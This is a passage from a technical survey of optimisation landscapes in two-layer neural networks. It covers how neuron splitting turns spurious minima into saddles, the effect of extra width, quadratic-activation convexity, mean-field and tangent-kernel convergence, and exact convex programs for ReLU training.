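A ReLU has no second derivative at its kink, but we can compute the effect of a split directly. With the output weights fixed at 1, we split $w$ into $\alpha w$ and $(1-\alpha)w$, where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1, and then move the two parts to $\alpha w+h$ and $(1-\alpha)w-h$. Their sum is still $w$, so the output doesn't change on inputs where both parts are active or both are off. On inputs near the boundary $w\cdot x=0$ where only one part is active, the two together output more than the original neuron, because $\max(0,p)+\max(0,q)\ge\max(0,p+q)$.

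As $w\cdot x$ passes through zero, this extra output forms a triangle of height $|h\cdot x|$ and area $(h\cdot x)^2/(2\alpha(1-\alpha))$. For Gaussian inputs, the loss therefore changes to second order by

$$\frac{1}{2\alpha(1-\alpha)\sqrt{2\pi}\,\|w\|}\;\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-T(x))\,(h\cdot x)^2\;\big|\;w\cdot x=0\big].$$

Turning the parts of a split neuron away from each other lowers the loss if the student's output on the neuron's boundary is too low on average, weighted by $(h\cdot x)^2$, and raises it if the output is too high. At the saddle on the bisector of two orthogonal teacher neurons, the output on the boundary is too low, so turning the parts apart lowers the loss.

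Averaging over all directions of $h$ gives a simpler test. Let $\theta_{ij}$ be the angle between student neurons $i$ and $j$, and $\varphi_{im}$ the angle between student neuron $i$ and teacher neuron $m$. The average change has the same sign as

$$\sum_{j\ne i}\|w_j\|\sin\theta_{ij}-\sum_{m}\|v_m\|\sin\varphi_{im}.$$

If this is negative, moving in some direction lowers the loss, and splitting neuron $i$ gives a saddle. With two-dimensional inputs there is only one direction perpendicular to $w_i$, so a positive value also means that the split creates no descent direction.

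### Orthonormal teachers

Safran and colleagues prove that extra neurons can turn spurious minima into saddles when the teacher has $k$ orthonormal neurons. If a student with at most $k$ neurons is at a spurious minimum, and the lengths of its neurons add up to at most $k$, then it has at least one neuron that gives a saddle when split in any proportions.

The condition on the lengths comes from the test above. The squared cosines between one student neuron and the teacher neurons add up to at most 1, so the squared sines add up to at least $k-1$, and so do the sines. The student's sum is at most the total length of the other student neurons. If some neuron has length 1 or more, the others have total length at most $k-1$. If every neuron is shorter than 1, that total is below $k-1$ whichever neuron we split. The difference is therefore never positive for a suitable neuron, and it is zero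 only if that neuron lies along a teacher neuron's line and is perpendicular to every other student neuron.

Nobody has proved that the lengths always add up to at most $k$. Safran and colleagues checked this at widths from 6 to 100, with 500 random starts per width and another 100 starts from very long weight vectors. Every minimum they found met the condition, and splitting any of its neurons gave a saddle. For the six-neuron minimum with one opposed neuron, the lengths add up to about 5.98. In the test for the opposed neuron, the two values are 5.19 and 5.43, so splitting it gives a saddle.

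Training can escape that saddle and still fail, because a new minimum may lie nearby. Safran and Shamir found one with eight teacher neurons and nine student neurons. Seven student neurons each nearly match a different teacher neuron. The other two are 40 degrees apart and point away from the eighth teacher neuron, at angles of about 120 and 160 degrees to it. They look like an opposed neuron that split into two parts, which then turned away from each other. The loss is 0.0206, compared with an average of 0.021 at the spurious minima for equal width.

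In 1,000 runs, training rarely ended at a spurious minimum when the teacher was narrow but often did when it was wide.

| Teacher neurons | Equal width | One extra neuron | Two extra neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% | none found |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% | none found |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% | none found |
| 16 | 85.1% | 18% | none found |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | none found |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% | not tested |

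Safran and Shamir's computer-assisted proof also confirms that spurious minima exist when the student has one more neuron than the teacher, for teachers with 8 neurons and with 10 to 19. They found none in students of up to 20 neurons with two or more extra neurons.

The exact symmetry of these minima makes it possible to say more at larger widths. Arjevani and Field (2022), in *Annihilation of Spurious Minima in Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, follow several families of minima as the student gains neurons:

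- The family in which every neuron is opposed turns into saddles with one extra neuron. The downward curvature is slight, about −0.0075 for large $k$.
- The family with one opposed neuron survives one extra neuron, though its minima then start at 8 teacher neurons instead of 6. With two extra neurons it turns into saddles with at least $k-2$ independent directions of descent.
- Families with more exceptional neurons may survive two extra neurons.

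For the second family, the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian falls as neurons are added. For large $k$ it is about 0.091 at equal width, about 0.004 with one extra neuron, and negative with two. Arjevani and Field show that it is negative using only the block of the Hessian that belongs to two of the neurons. This block has an eigenvalue of about −0.12, and the smallest eigenvalue of the whole matrix can't be larger than that. Extra neurons thus remove the minimum by creating a direction in which the loss decreases. They lower the loss at the point itself only slightly, from a leading term of $0.297/k$ at equal width to about $0.267/k$ with either one or two extra neurons.

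Huang and colleagues repeated their runs against a 17-neuron teacher with wider students. In their table sorting runs by the number of opposed neurons, 13.1% of runs reached the global minimum at equal width, 59.3% with one extra neuron and 99.6% with two. With one extra neuron, no run ended with exactly one opposed neuron, but 2.1% ended with two, 10.8% with three and 9.0% with four. With two extra neurons, 0.36% of runs still ended with two or three opposed neurons, which is near the lowest rate that 1,000 runs per width can detect.

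Huang and colleagues conclude that one extra neuron eliminates the family with one opposed neuron, which seems to conflict with Arjevani and Field's theorem. The two groups may be counting different things. In the nine-neuron minimum above, two student neurons point away from the same teacher neuron, so there are two opposed students but only one unmatched teacher neuron.

The success rates for plain gradient descent are different in a second table by Huang and colleagues, which compares optimisers. They are 13.3%, 64.2% and 77.5% with zero, one and two extra neurons. Training the output weights as well raises the rate with two extra neurons to 99.5%. Both tables show a large benefit from extra neurons, but they are inconsistent on whether two are nearly always enough.

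### A teacher for which no width is enough

For some teachers, spurious minima exist however wide the student is. In October 2026 Zimmermann and colleagues gave an example with two-dimensional inputs and three teacher neurons of length 1, pointing at 0, 150 and 240 degrees. For every student width of three or more, the population loss has a spurious minimum where all output weights are positive. The result has been verified in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

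The proof starts from a numerical candidate for three student neurons. The loss is strongly convex in a small box around it, and the gradient at the centre is very small, so the box contains exactly one minimum. The loss at this minimum cannot be zero, because the teacher neuron at 0 degrees has a kink where no student neuron has one. The Gaussian formula gives a loss of about 0.0042 at the candidate, which leaves roughly 1.7% of the teacher's variance unexplained.

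Each student neuron points within about 10 degrees of the opposite of a teacher neuron. The splitting test gives a different answer for each:

| Student direction | Length | Nearly opposite the teacher at | Student sum | Teacher sum | After splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320° | 1.000 | 150° | 1.65 | 1.80 | saddle |
| 190° | 1.391 | 0° | 1.27 | 1.58 | saddle |
| 65° | 0.604 | 240° | 2.11 | 2.00 | minimum |

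On the boundary of the neuron at 65 degrees, the student's output is already too high on average. Separating the two parts would raise it further, so the split point remains a minimum. Zimmermann and colleagues prove this for any number of parts by showing that, near this direction, replacing the parts with one neuron at their weighted average direction never raises the loss. All the extra neurons can therefore be parts of one short neuron without removing the minimum.

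This does not contradict the theorems and experiments for orthonormal teachers, because they do not cover a planar teacher with three neurons. Even the conclusion of Safran and colleagues holds here, since it requires only that splitting at least one neuron gives a saddle, and splitting two of the three does. The wider network still has a minimum as long as one neuron can be split without creating a saddle.

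The minima of the wider networks are flat, and a path leads out of them to lower loss. Moving all the length of one part to another leaves the function unchanged and the first part empty. This empty neuron can then turn to 240 degrees without changing the loss, and lengthening it there lowers the loss at an initial rate of about 0.015 per unit of length. Gradient descent does not follow this path because the loss is constant along its first stretch. The theorem does not establish how often training reaches these minima. They may be rare in practice, because a wide student with random directions would first have to gather all its neurons into three directions. But because they exist, no proof can show that a large enough finite width makes this landscape benign.

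Extra neurons can also end up sharing the same directions. For two-dimensional inputs, Zimmermann and colleagues prove that at any critical point with positive output weights, the student has at most twice as many distinct directions as the teacher has neurons. With the three-neuron teacher, a 1,000-neuron student at such a point has at most six directions.

### Adding a linear term

For planar teachers, the linear term that Zimmermann and colleagues add can remove what extra width cannot. The student computes a linear skip $b\cdot x$ plus the usual sum of ReLU neurons, and $b$ is trained along with the other weights. Their theorem on local minima with non-negative student output weights holds for inputs of any dimension, provided that the teacher's output weights are positive and the student has at least as many neurons as the teacher.

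Since $\max(0,z)=\tfrac12|z|+\tfrac12z$, the skip connection can supply the linear parts, leaving only the $|z|$ terms to the hidden neurons. For two-dimensional inputs, each neuron then amounts to a line through the origin. Without the skip connection, the loss has an extra term that couples the neurons' directions. When the output weights are 1, this term is $\tfrac18\big\|\sum_iw_i-\sum_mv_m\big\|^2$.

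The proof tracks how strongly the error correlates with $|u\cdot x|$ as the direction $u$ turns. At a critical point, this correlation and its slope are zero on every student line. Between the student and teacher lines, the correlation satisfies the equation of a thin elastic ring, with forces pushing the ring in or out at those lines. Zimmermann and colleagues deduce two facts about any spurious minimum with positive output weights. First, the correlation curves downwards at every student line, so two student neurons on the same line can be separated to lower the loss. All student neurons must therefore lie on different lines. Second, every gap between neighbouring student lines contains at least one teacher line. A student network with more neurons than the teacher cannot satisfy both conditions, so it has no spurious minima of this kind.

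At equal width the lines can alternate perfectly, and the proof needs an explicit direction of descent, which an AI-assisted search found. Lean verified the inequality showing that the loss has negative curvature in that direction, but the researchers could not turn the verification into a short, readable argument.

The result requires non-negative output weights, but in practice students usually start with output weights of both signs. Zimmermann and colleagues conjecture that the result also holds when the teacher does not lie in a plane, but their proof relies on the order of lines around a circle, which has no obvious counterpart in higher dimensions.

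### More neurons than training examples

If the student has at least as many neurons as a finite training set has examples, Venturi and colleagues, and also Li, Ding and Sun, construct a path to a global minimum along which the loss never rises.

For each neuron, list its outputs on the $N$ training inputs. Suppose that some of these lists are linear combinations of the others.

1. Transfer the output weights of the redundant neurons to the others, so that the network's outputs stay the same. The redundant neurons now have output weight zero.
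2. Change the hidden weights of one redundant neuron, which has no effect on the loss, until its list is no longer a combination of the others.
3. Repeat until the lists span everything that the activation can produce on these inputs. This takes at most $N$ neurons.
4. Move the output weights in a straight line to their best values. The loss is convex in the output weights, so it never rises on the way.

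The network's loss therefore has no spurious valleys, although flat spurious minima can remain, such as the one at the best-fitting line in the three-point example. The network can leave that minimum if a spare neuron with zero output weight moves until it computes $\max(0,x-1)$, and its output weight $t$ then rises from 0 to 1 while the line is scaled by $1-t$. The loss during this second step is $(1-t)^2/36$, which falls to zero.

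The same argument works for any number of examples if the activation can produce only a limited variety of functions. With the activation $z^2$ and $d$ inputs, every neuron is a combination of $d(d+1)/2$ products of coordinates, so 55 neurons are enough for ten-dimensional inputs, whatever the data. The ReLU has no such limit. Venturi and colleagues prove that, for activations without this limit, some data distributions produce spurious valleys at any given width. They also show that in wide networks these valleys occur only at low loss and that a random start usually avoids them. Li and colleagues construct strict spurious minima for a large class of networks below a threshold width, which confirms that narrow and wide networks differ.

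### The cost in speed

Extra neurons make success more likely, but they can slow the final approach to it. Suppose two student neurons together match one teacher neuron of length 1, each with half its length. The error is zero, so the second-order effect of separating them vanishes. If they move apart by $h$ and $-h$, perpendicular to the teacher neuron, squaring the triangular extra output and averaging gives

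$$L\approx\frac{4}{3\pi}\|h\|^3.$$

The loss is almost flat near its minimum. Under gradient flow, $\|h\|$ shrinks at a rate of $\tfrac2\pi\|h\|^2$, so after a long time $\tau$ it is about $\pi/(2\tau)$ and the loss is about $\pi^2/(6\tau^3)$. With a single student neuron close to the teacher, the loss instead shrinks like $e^{-\tau}$.

*Over-Parameterization Exponentially Slows Down Gradient Descent for Learning a Single Neuron* (Xu and Du, 2023) proves that this rate is typical. With Gaussian inputs and two or more student ReLU neurons, gradient descent from a random start converges to the teacher neuron, and its loss after $T$ steps is at most a constant times $T^{-3}$. The paper also proves a matching lower bound for gradient flow. The pair of neurons above takes about 118 units of time to reach a loss of $10^{-6}$ and about 11,800 to reach $10^{-12}$, while a single neuron reaches $10^{-12}$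 in about 28. The slowdown therefore matters mainly for high precision, but a successful run could be counted as a failure if it has to reach a tiny loss within a time limit.

Safran and colleagues show that, close to a global minimum where several student neurons share each teacher neuron, the loss curves upwards away from that minimum in most directions. Progress is slow only in directions where the movements of the students sharing a teacher neuron cancel out. They also prove that gradient descent with a little random noise at every step gets close to the minimum in a region where a slightly stronger version of this property holds. For the ReLU loss, that stronger version is a conjecture that their numerical tests support.

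## Changing variables to recover convexity

Whether a loss is convex depends on the variables that describe the network. The loss $\tfrac12(aw-1)^2$ of a linear neuron is not convex in $a$ and $w$, but it is convex in the product $p=aw$. Some nonlinear shallow networks also have variables in which the loss is convex, or nearly so. Each change of variables has a drawback, such as an unusual activation, an enormous width, hidden weights that barely change during training, or a number of variables that grows exponentially with the dimension of the data.

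Most of these formulations lead to the same test for a global minimum: adding a very small neuron in any direction must not lower the loss. At a spurious minimum, some new neuron would lower the loss, but the network is stuck because its existing neurons cannot reproduce that neuron's effect.

### Quadratic activations

With the activation $z^2$ and all output weights fixed at 1, the network computes

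$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n(w_i\cdot x)^2=x^\top Mx,\qquad M=\sum_{i=1}^n w_iw_i^\top.$$

The output is linear in the entries of the $d\times d$ matrix $M$, so the squared loss is convex in $M$. The matrix is positive semidefinite, meaning $u^\top Mu\ge0$ for every vector $u$, and the positive semidefinite matrices form a convex set. The network can produce all of them if it has $n\ge d$ neurons, but if it has fewer, it can produce only those of rank at most $n$, which do not form a convex set.

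Gradient descent changes the weights, not $M$, so convexity in $M$ does not immediately show that training succeeds. A short argument closes the gap. Let

$$G=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\big(f(x_j)-y_j\big)\,x_jx_j^\top$$

be the gradient of the loss with respect to $M$. A small new neuron $u$ would add $uu^\top$ to $M$ and change the loss by about $u^\top Gu$. The gradient with respect to an existing neuron is $2Gw_i$, so $Gw_i=0$ at every local minimum.

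Suppose that the weight vectors are linearly dependent at a local minimum, so that $\sum_ic_iw_i=0$ for some numbers with $\sum_ic_i^2=1$. Replace each $w_i$ by $w_i+\varepsilon c_iu$. The terms proportional to $\varepsilon$ cancel, and $M$ becomes $M+\varepsilon^2uu^\top$. Together, the existing neurons have imitated a new one. The loss cannot fall, so $u^\top Gu\ge0$ for every $u$. Now let $M'$ be any other positive semidefinite matrix, and write $\langle A,B\rangle$ for the sum of the products of matching entries. By convexity,

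$$L(M')\ge L(M)+\langle G,M'\rangle-\langle G,M\rangle\ge L(M),$$

because $\langle G,M\rangle=\sum_iw_i^\top Gw_i=0$ and $\langle G,M'\rangle$ is a sum of terms $u^\top Gu$. The local minimum is therefore global.

If $n>d$, the weight vectors are always dependent. If $n=d$ and they are independent, they span the whole space, so $Gw_i=0$ forces $G=0$, and the point is again a global minimum. So every local minimum is global when there are at least as many neurons as input dimensions. Every other critical point is a strict saddle, since some $u$ has $u^\top Gu<0$. *On the Power of Over-parametrization in Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation* (Du and Lee, 2018) proves this for any data set and any smooth convex loss, with or without weight decay, a penalty proportional to the squared length of the weights. The argument still holds with weight decay because $\sum_i\|w_i\|^2$ is the trace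 of $M$, which is linear in $M$.

### Signs and narrower networks

To allow negative outputs, Soltanolkotabi, Javanmard and Lee (2017), in *Theoretical insights into the optimization landscape of over-parameterized shallow neural networks*, fix at least $d$ positive and at least $d$ negative output weights, which takes at least $2d$ neurons. Again there are no spurious minima and all saddles are strict, for any data. The argument above extends to this case. If the positive neurons do not span the space, they are dependent and can reproduce the effect of adding a positive neuron, so $u^\top Gu\ge0$ for every $u$. Likewise, if the negative neurons do not span the space, $u^\top Gu\le0$ for every $u$. If neither group spans the space, both inequalities hold and $G=0$. If either group does, the first-order conditions give $G=0$.

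Soltanolkotabi and colleagues also show that for almost all inputs the minimum loss is zero, even with arbitrary labels, if the number of examples is between $d$ and a constant times $d^2$. For Gaussian inputs and labels from a quadratic teacher whose output weights all have the same sign, they show that any point with a small gradient and no strongly negative curvature has a small loss. Perturbed gradient descent finds such points in polynomial time.

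Training the output weights as well brings spurious minima back at every width. Kazemipour, Larsen and Druckmann (2020), in *Avoiding Spurious Local Minima in Deep Quadratic Networks*, give a simple example in which all labels are positive, all hidden weights are zero and all output weights are negative. After any small change to the weights, the network's outputs are still zero or negative, so no prediction gets closer to its label. With $2d+1$ or more neurons, these minima lie in flat regions with a path out along which the loss never increases, but gradient descent can still stop there.

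Kazemipour and colleagues fix this by adding a trainable multiple of $\|x\|^2$ to the output. The derivative of the loss with respect to the new coefficient is the trace of $G$, so the trace is zero at any critical point. They show that, with probability one over the random start, $G$ or $-G$ would be positive semidefinite at any remaining bad point. A semidefinite matrix with zero trace is zero, so the point is a global minimum. With this extra term, $d$ neurons are enough.

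For small data sets the width can be well below $d$. Du and Lee add a tiny random penalty $\langle C,M\rangle$, where $C$ is positive semidefinite, and prove that all local minima are global and all saddles strict if $n(n+1)/2>N$. For 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions, 45 neurons are enough. If the $n$ weight vectors at a critical point were independent, a matrix built from $C$ and the $N$ prediction errors would map them all to zero. That imposes $n(n+1)/2$ conditions on $C$, and only the $N$ errors can be adjusted to meet them. For a random $C$ this is impossible with probability one, so the weight vectors are dependent and the imitation argument applies.

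Even fewer neurons are enough when a narrow teacher produces the labels. For Gaussian inputs and a teacher with $r$ quadratic neurons, McRae (2025), in *Phase retrieval and matrix sensing via benign and overparametrized nonconvex optimization*, shows that a student with on the order of $r\log d$ neurons has a benign landscape, and that the number of examples required is of the best possible order. In McRae's experiments with one teacher neuron and 50 input dimensions, students with three neurons always recovered the teacher, while students with one or two failed on some of the same data.

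Extra width can do harm in related problems, such as recovering a low-rank matrix from general random measurements, where the measurement matrices need not be positive semidefinite. *Sharp recovery and landscape guarantees for the nonconvex matrix LASSO* (2026) reports experiments on this problem with Gaussian measurements, in which the landscape was benign at the true rank but had spurious minima at slightly higher ranks. Quadratic networks avoid this harm because both $M$ and the measurements $xx^\top$ are positive semidefinite. A positive semidefinite error in $M$ raises the output on every input, so its effects cannot cancel out across the data, whatever its rank.

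### How much data a wide quadratic network needs

A network that reaches the lowest training loss has not necessarily learned the teacher. Two recent analyses determine when it has, for Gaussian inputs, a teacher whose width is a fixed fraction of $d$, and a number of examples proportional to $d^2$. *The Nuclear Route* (Erba, Troiani and colleagues, 2025) derives the exact training and test errors of the global minima when the student has at least $d$ neurons. These errors do not depend on the student's width if the weight decay is scaled to match. Weight decay penalises the sum of the eigenvalues of $M$, which favours low-rank matrices, so a very wide student computes a function that a narrow one could compute.

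Martin, Biroli and Bach (2026), in *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks*, extend the analysis to students narrower than $d$ and to the course of training. They assume that late in training the network's early history no longer matters, an approximation that closely matches their simulations. Training then acts as if the student were given the teacher's matrix plus random noise. Weight decay subtracts a threshold from every eigenvalue of this noisy matrix, and a student with $n$ neurons keeps the $n$ largest eigenvalues that remain positive. If fewer than $n$ remain, additional neurons change nothing.

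For a teacher with 20 neurons in 100 dimensions, their formulas give these numbers:

| Student | Condition | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 20 neurons | recovers the teacher | 1,800 |
| 44 or more neurons | recovers the teacher with vanishingly weak weight decay | 2,600 |
| 100 or more neurons | only one matrix $M$ fits the data | 3,400 |

The formulas are exact only in the limit of large $d$. Between 2,600 and 3,400 examples, a wide student can fit the training set with many matrices, and weak weight decay selects the right one. A student that is too wide therefore needs about 800 more examples here, however wide it is.

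This convexity depends on the quadratic activation, which limits the network to quadratic functions. Once the network has enough neurons to produce every suitable $M$, adding more does not expand the set of functions it can compute. Recovering $M$ also does not identify the teacher's neurons, because different sets of neurons can give the same $M$. The tensor method resolves this ambiguity by using averages of higher degree.

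### A distribution over neurons

For other activations, no small matrix summarises the network, but a distribution over neurons does. Divide the output by the width, so that the network computes the average of $a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$ over its neurons. This average depends only on how the neurons are distributed in weight space. For a general probability distribution $\mu$ over neurons, the output is

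$$f_\mu(x)=\int a\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\,d\mu(a,w).$$

The network's output is linear in the distribution $\mu$ of its neurons, so any convex loss on the output is convex in $\mu$. The midpoint of two distributions takes half of its neurons from each, rather than averaging their weight vectors. Two copies of a teacher that differ only in the order of their neurons have the same distribution, so the argument for non-convexity based on swapping neurons no longer applies.

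Convexity in $\mu$ does not automatically help training. It describes how the loss behaves along mixtures of distributions, where neurons vanish from one place and appear in another, but gradient descent can only move neurons continuously. For example, if all neurons start out identical, they remain identical even though the loss is convex in $\mu$.

Chizat and Bach (2018), in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models using Optimal Transport*, found conditions under which gradient flow nevertheless reaches a global minimum, provided the distribution of neurons converges as training continues. The network must be infinitely wide, with both layers trained. Its initial neurons must cover all directions or, for a bounded activation such as the sigmoid, all hidden weight vectors. Each neuron's output must also depend smoothly on its weights, which excludes a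 ReLU network on a finite training set.

If the limit were not a global minimum, adding a small neuron in some region of weight space would lower the loss. With an activation that scales like the ReLU, the force on a small neuron is proportional to its size, so any neuron that stayed in this region would grow exponentially. Gradient flow deforms the distribution continuously and cannot open a gap in its coverage, so some neurons are always in the region, and their growth would contradict convergence.

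The theorem implies that a finite network gets as close as desired to the minimum loss if it is wide enough and trains for long enough, but it assumes convergence and bounds neither the width nor the training time. A finite network also follows the infinite one only approximately, and standard bounds on the gap between them grow exponentially with training time. Covering all directions can also take a very large number of neurons. If the helpful directions in 100 dimensions were those within 45 degrees of some unknown vector, a network would need about $10^{16}$ random neurons to have one among them. Training may succeed with far fewer, but the theorem cannot show this.

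The change of variables does not remove bad critical points either. The spurious minima that Zimmermann and colleagues found at every finite width of three or more have all their neurons in three directions, so they do not contradict a theorem about initializations that cover every direction.

Adding noise to the training steps gives a provable convergence rate. *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics* (Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki, 2022) proves that training converges exponentially fast for infinitely wide networks with noise and weight decay. The noise changes the objective slightly, and the guaranteed rate can become exponentially small as the noise decreases.

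### Weights that barely move

A different scaling gives explicit widths. Divide the output by $\sqrt n$ instead of $n$, fix the output weights at random signs, and start the hidden weights from a standard Gaussian. Kolomyaki, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence Analysis of Two-Layer Neural Networks under Gaussian Input Masking*, describe this as a widely studied set-up for ReLU networks. The useful variables are the network's predictions $u_1,\dots,u_N$ on the training set. In these variables the loss $\tfrac12\|u-y\|^2$ is convex, and gradient flow on the hidden weights moves the predictions according to

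$$\frac{du}{d\tau}=-H(u-y),\qquad H_{ij}=(x_i\cdot x_j)\times\text{the fraction of neurons active on both }x_i\text{ and }x_j.$$

The matrix $H$ is called the tangent kernel. If it were constant and had only positive eigenvalues, the errors would decay exponentially. But it changes whenever a neuron switches on or off on some example.

In *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, Du, Zhai and colleagues (2019) prove that if a network is wide enough, the Gram matrix that determines how its predictions evolve hardly changes during training. They assume inputs of length 1, no two of them parallel, and bounded labels.

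1. At the start, a wide network's $H$ is close to its average over random neurons, whose entries are $(x_i\cdot x_j)(\pi-\theta_{ij})/(2\pi)$, where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the inputs. The smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_0$ of this average is positive because no two inputs are parallel.
2. If no neuron has moved further than a distance $R$, a neuron can have switched on or off on example $i$ only if $|w\cdot x_i|\le R$ at the start. This has a probability of at most about $0.8R$. With $R$ of order $\lambda_0/N^2$, so few neurons switch that the smallest eigenvalue of $H$ stays above $\lambda_0/2$.
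3. While it does, the squared error shrinks at least as fast as $e^{-\lambda_0\tau}$.
4. Each neuron moves at a speed of at most $\sqrt{N/n}\,\|u-y\|$. Since the error decays exponentially and starts at order $\sqrt N$, the total distance is at most of order $N/(\lambda_0\sqrt n)$.

If the distance in step 4 is below the $R$ of step 2, no neuron ever moves far enough to end the exponential decay. This requires $N/(\lambda_0\sqrt n)$ to be smaller than $\lambda_0/N^2$, and therefore a width of order

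$$n\gtrsim\frac{N^6}{\lambda_0^4}.$$

The full theorem covers gradient descent with small steps and adds a factor $1/\delta^3$ for a failure probability of $\delta$. In the terms used earlier, the loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality with constant $\lambda_0/2$ in a region that training never leaves.

For 100 examples, $N^6$ is $10^{12}$ neurons, and the factor $1/\lambda_0^4$ multiplies this by at least 16 because $\lambda_0$ is at most ½. Later proofs need far fewer neurons. *Towards Moderate Overparameterization* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2019) shows that for well-spread data, the number of hidden weights only needs to exceed roughly the square of the number of examples. That means about 10,000 neurons for 1,000 examples in 100 dimensions. Kolomyaki and colleagues extend the method to training in which each input coordinate is multiplied by random Gaussian noise, and prove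 linear convergence down to an error level set by the size of the noise.

The main objection is that such a network learns no features. With the output divided by $\sqrt n$, each of the $n$ neurons needs to move only a distance of order $1/\sqrt n$ to change the output by a fixed amount. The hidden directions therefore stay near their random initial values, and the trained network is close to a linear model on fixed random features. If the output is divided by $n$ instead, the distance each neuron must move does not shrink as the width grows.

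Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2019), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call this behaviour lazy training and show that scale causes it, even without great width. Multiplying a model's output by a large constant, while keeping its initial output near zero, makes even a small model lazy, because tiny changes in the weights are then enough to fit the data. In their experiments, convolutional networks for image classification performed worse when trained this way, so they think lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of neural networks.

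The drawback also shows up in theory. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, study inputs drawn uniformly from a high-dimensional sphere. With far fewer than $d^2$ examples, a kernel method of this type can learn only the linear part of the target, which for a single ReLU neuron is about 73% of the variance. Gradient descent that turns a student neuron towards the teacher needs a number of examples roughly proportional to $d$ to learn the whole target. The tangent-kernel theorem guarantees zero training loss, which is much weaker than finding the teacher.

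### An exact convex program for ReLU networks

Pilanci and Ergen (2020), in *Neural Networks are Convex Regularizers*, convert the training of a shallow ReLU network of moderate width into a convex problem without any approximation. The conversion requires weight decay on both layers. The training objective is

$$\frac12\sum_{j=1}^N\big(f(x_j)-y_j\big)^2+\frac\beta2\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\|w_i\|^2+a_i^2\big).$$

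Among the rescalings that leave a neuron's output unchanged, the one with $\|w_i\|=|a_i|$ has the smallest penalty, which is $\beta\|v\|$ with $v=|a_i|w_i$.

Next, we group the neurons by activation pattern, the list of training examples on which a neuron is active. Let $X$ be the matrix with the inputs as rows, and let $D$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active example and a 0 for each inactive one. A neuron with this pattern and a positive output weight produces outputs $DXv$, which are linear in $v$. The vector $v$ has the pattern $D$ if it satisfies $N$ linear inequalities, one per example. We can merge two neurons with the same pattern and output sign by adding their vectors. The sum satisfies the same inequalities and gives the same total output, and its length is at most the sum of the two lengths.

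It is therefore enough to have one vector $v_p$ for positive output weights and one vector $v_p'$ for negative ones in each of the $P$ possible patterns. Training becomes

$$\min\ \frac12\Big\|\sum_{p=1}^PD_pX(v_p-v_p')-y\Big\|^2+\beta\sum_{p=1}^P\big(\|v_p\|+\|v_p'\|\big),$$

subject to the linear inequalities for each pattern. This problem is convex. Its minimum equals that of the original problem if the network is wide enough to hold the non-zero vectors of some optimal solution, and $N+1$ neurons are always enough. Each non-zero $v_p$ gives one neuron with output weight $\sqrt{\|v_p\|}$ and hidden weights $v_p/\sqrt{\|v_p\|}$.

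The price is the number of patterns. If the data matrix has rank $r$, the number is at most $2r\big(e(N-1)/r\big)^r$. For inputs in general position the exact count is twice the sum of the binomial coefficients $\binom{N-1}{k}$ for $k$ from 0 to $r-1$:

| Rank of the data | Patterns, 100 examples | Patterns, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 9,902 | 999,002 |
| 5 | 7.9 million | 83 billion |
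| 10 | 3.8 trillion | $5\times10^{21}$ |

A standard solver takes time of order $d^3r^3(N/r)^{3r}$. This is polynomial in $N$ and $d$ for a fixed rank but exponential in the rank, which is consistent with the NP-hardness of training in general. The enumeration method of Arora and colleagues also needs a fixed dimension, and its running time grows exponentially with the width. The convex program avoids exponential growth in the width because all neurons with the same pattern and sign share one vector.

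For high-rank data, one can sample some of the patterns and solve the smaller problem. *The Hidden Convex Optimization Landscape of Regularized Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Wang, Lacotte and Pilanci, 2022) proves that every stationary point of the original loss corresponds to a global minimum of such a smaller problem. This explains how gradient descent gets stuck. In the three-point example, every neuron at the spurious minimum is active on all three inputs, and no network with only that pattern can fit the data better than the best-fitting line. With a bias there are six patterns, including one for neurons active only on the third input. In the full convex program, the vector for this pattern can grow from zero, which lowers the loss immediately if the weight decay is weak.

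### What the convex program reveals about the original loss

The program also describes the global minima in the original weights. Let $\nu=y-f$ be the list of errors at a global minimum of a wide enough network. Adding a small neuron of size $c$ in a unit direction $u$ raises the penalty by $\beta c$ and can lower the squared error by up to $c\,\big|\sum_j\nu_j\max(0,u\cdot x_j)\big|$. Global optimality therefore means that

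$$\Big|\sum_{j=1}^N\nu_j\max(0,u\cdot x_j)\Big|\le\beta\quad\text{for every unit vector }u,$$

with equality for every neuron that the network uses. With quadratic activations the corresponding test only requires the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix. With ReLU neurons it requires a search over the activation patterns, which again can take exponential time.

Because the squared error is strictly convex in the predictions, all global minima make the same predictions on the training set and so have the same errors $\nu$. For each pattern and each sign of the output weight, at most one unit direction can reach equality. The neurons of every optimal network, whatever its width, therefore have directions from one finite list. Optimal networks can differ only in which of these directions they use, how much weight they give to each, and how they split neurons.

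Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2025), in *Exploring the Loss Landscape of Regularized Neural Networks via Convex Duality*, use this to show how the set of global minima changes with the width. At the smallest width that attains the optimum, the set consists of finitely many separate points. With $N+1$ neurons or more, the set is always connected, and from any weights some path leads to a global minimum without increasing the regularised loss. Kamber and Parhi describe the change in the set as a phase transition. Gradient descent does not necessarily follow these paths, or the ones that Venturi and colleagues constructed without weight decay.

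There is only a partial result about the minima themselves. As Kamber and Parhi report, Boursier and colleagues (2025) studied ReLU networks with weight decay, whose activation patterns divide the weight space into cells. They found that almost all cells contain no spurious minimum if the network is wide enough. The few remaining cells may contain many spurious minima, so this does not imply that almost all local minima are global. The result is informative mainly for training that starts from large weights.
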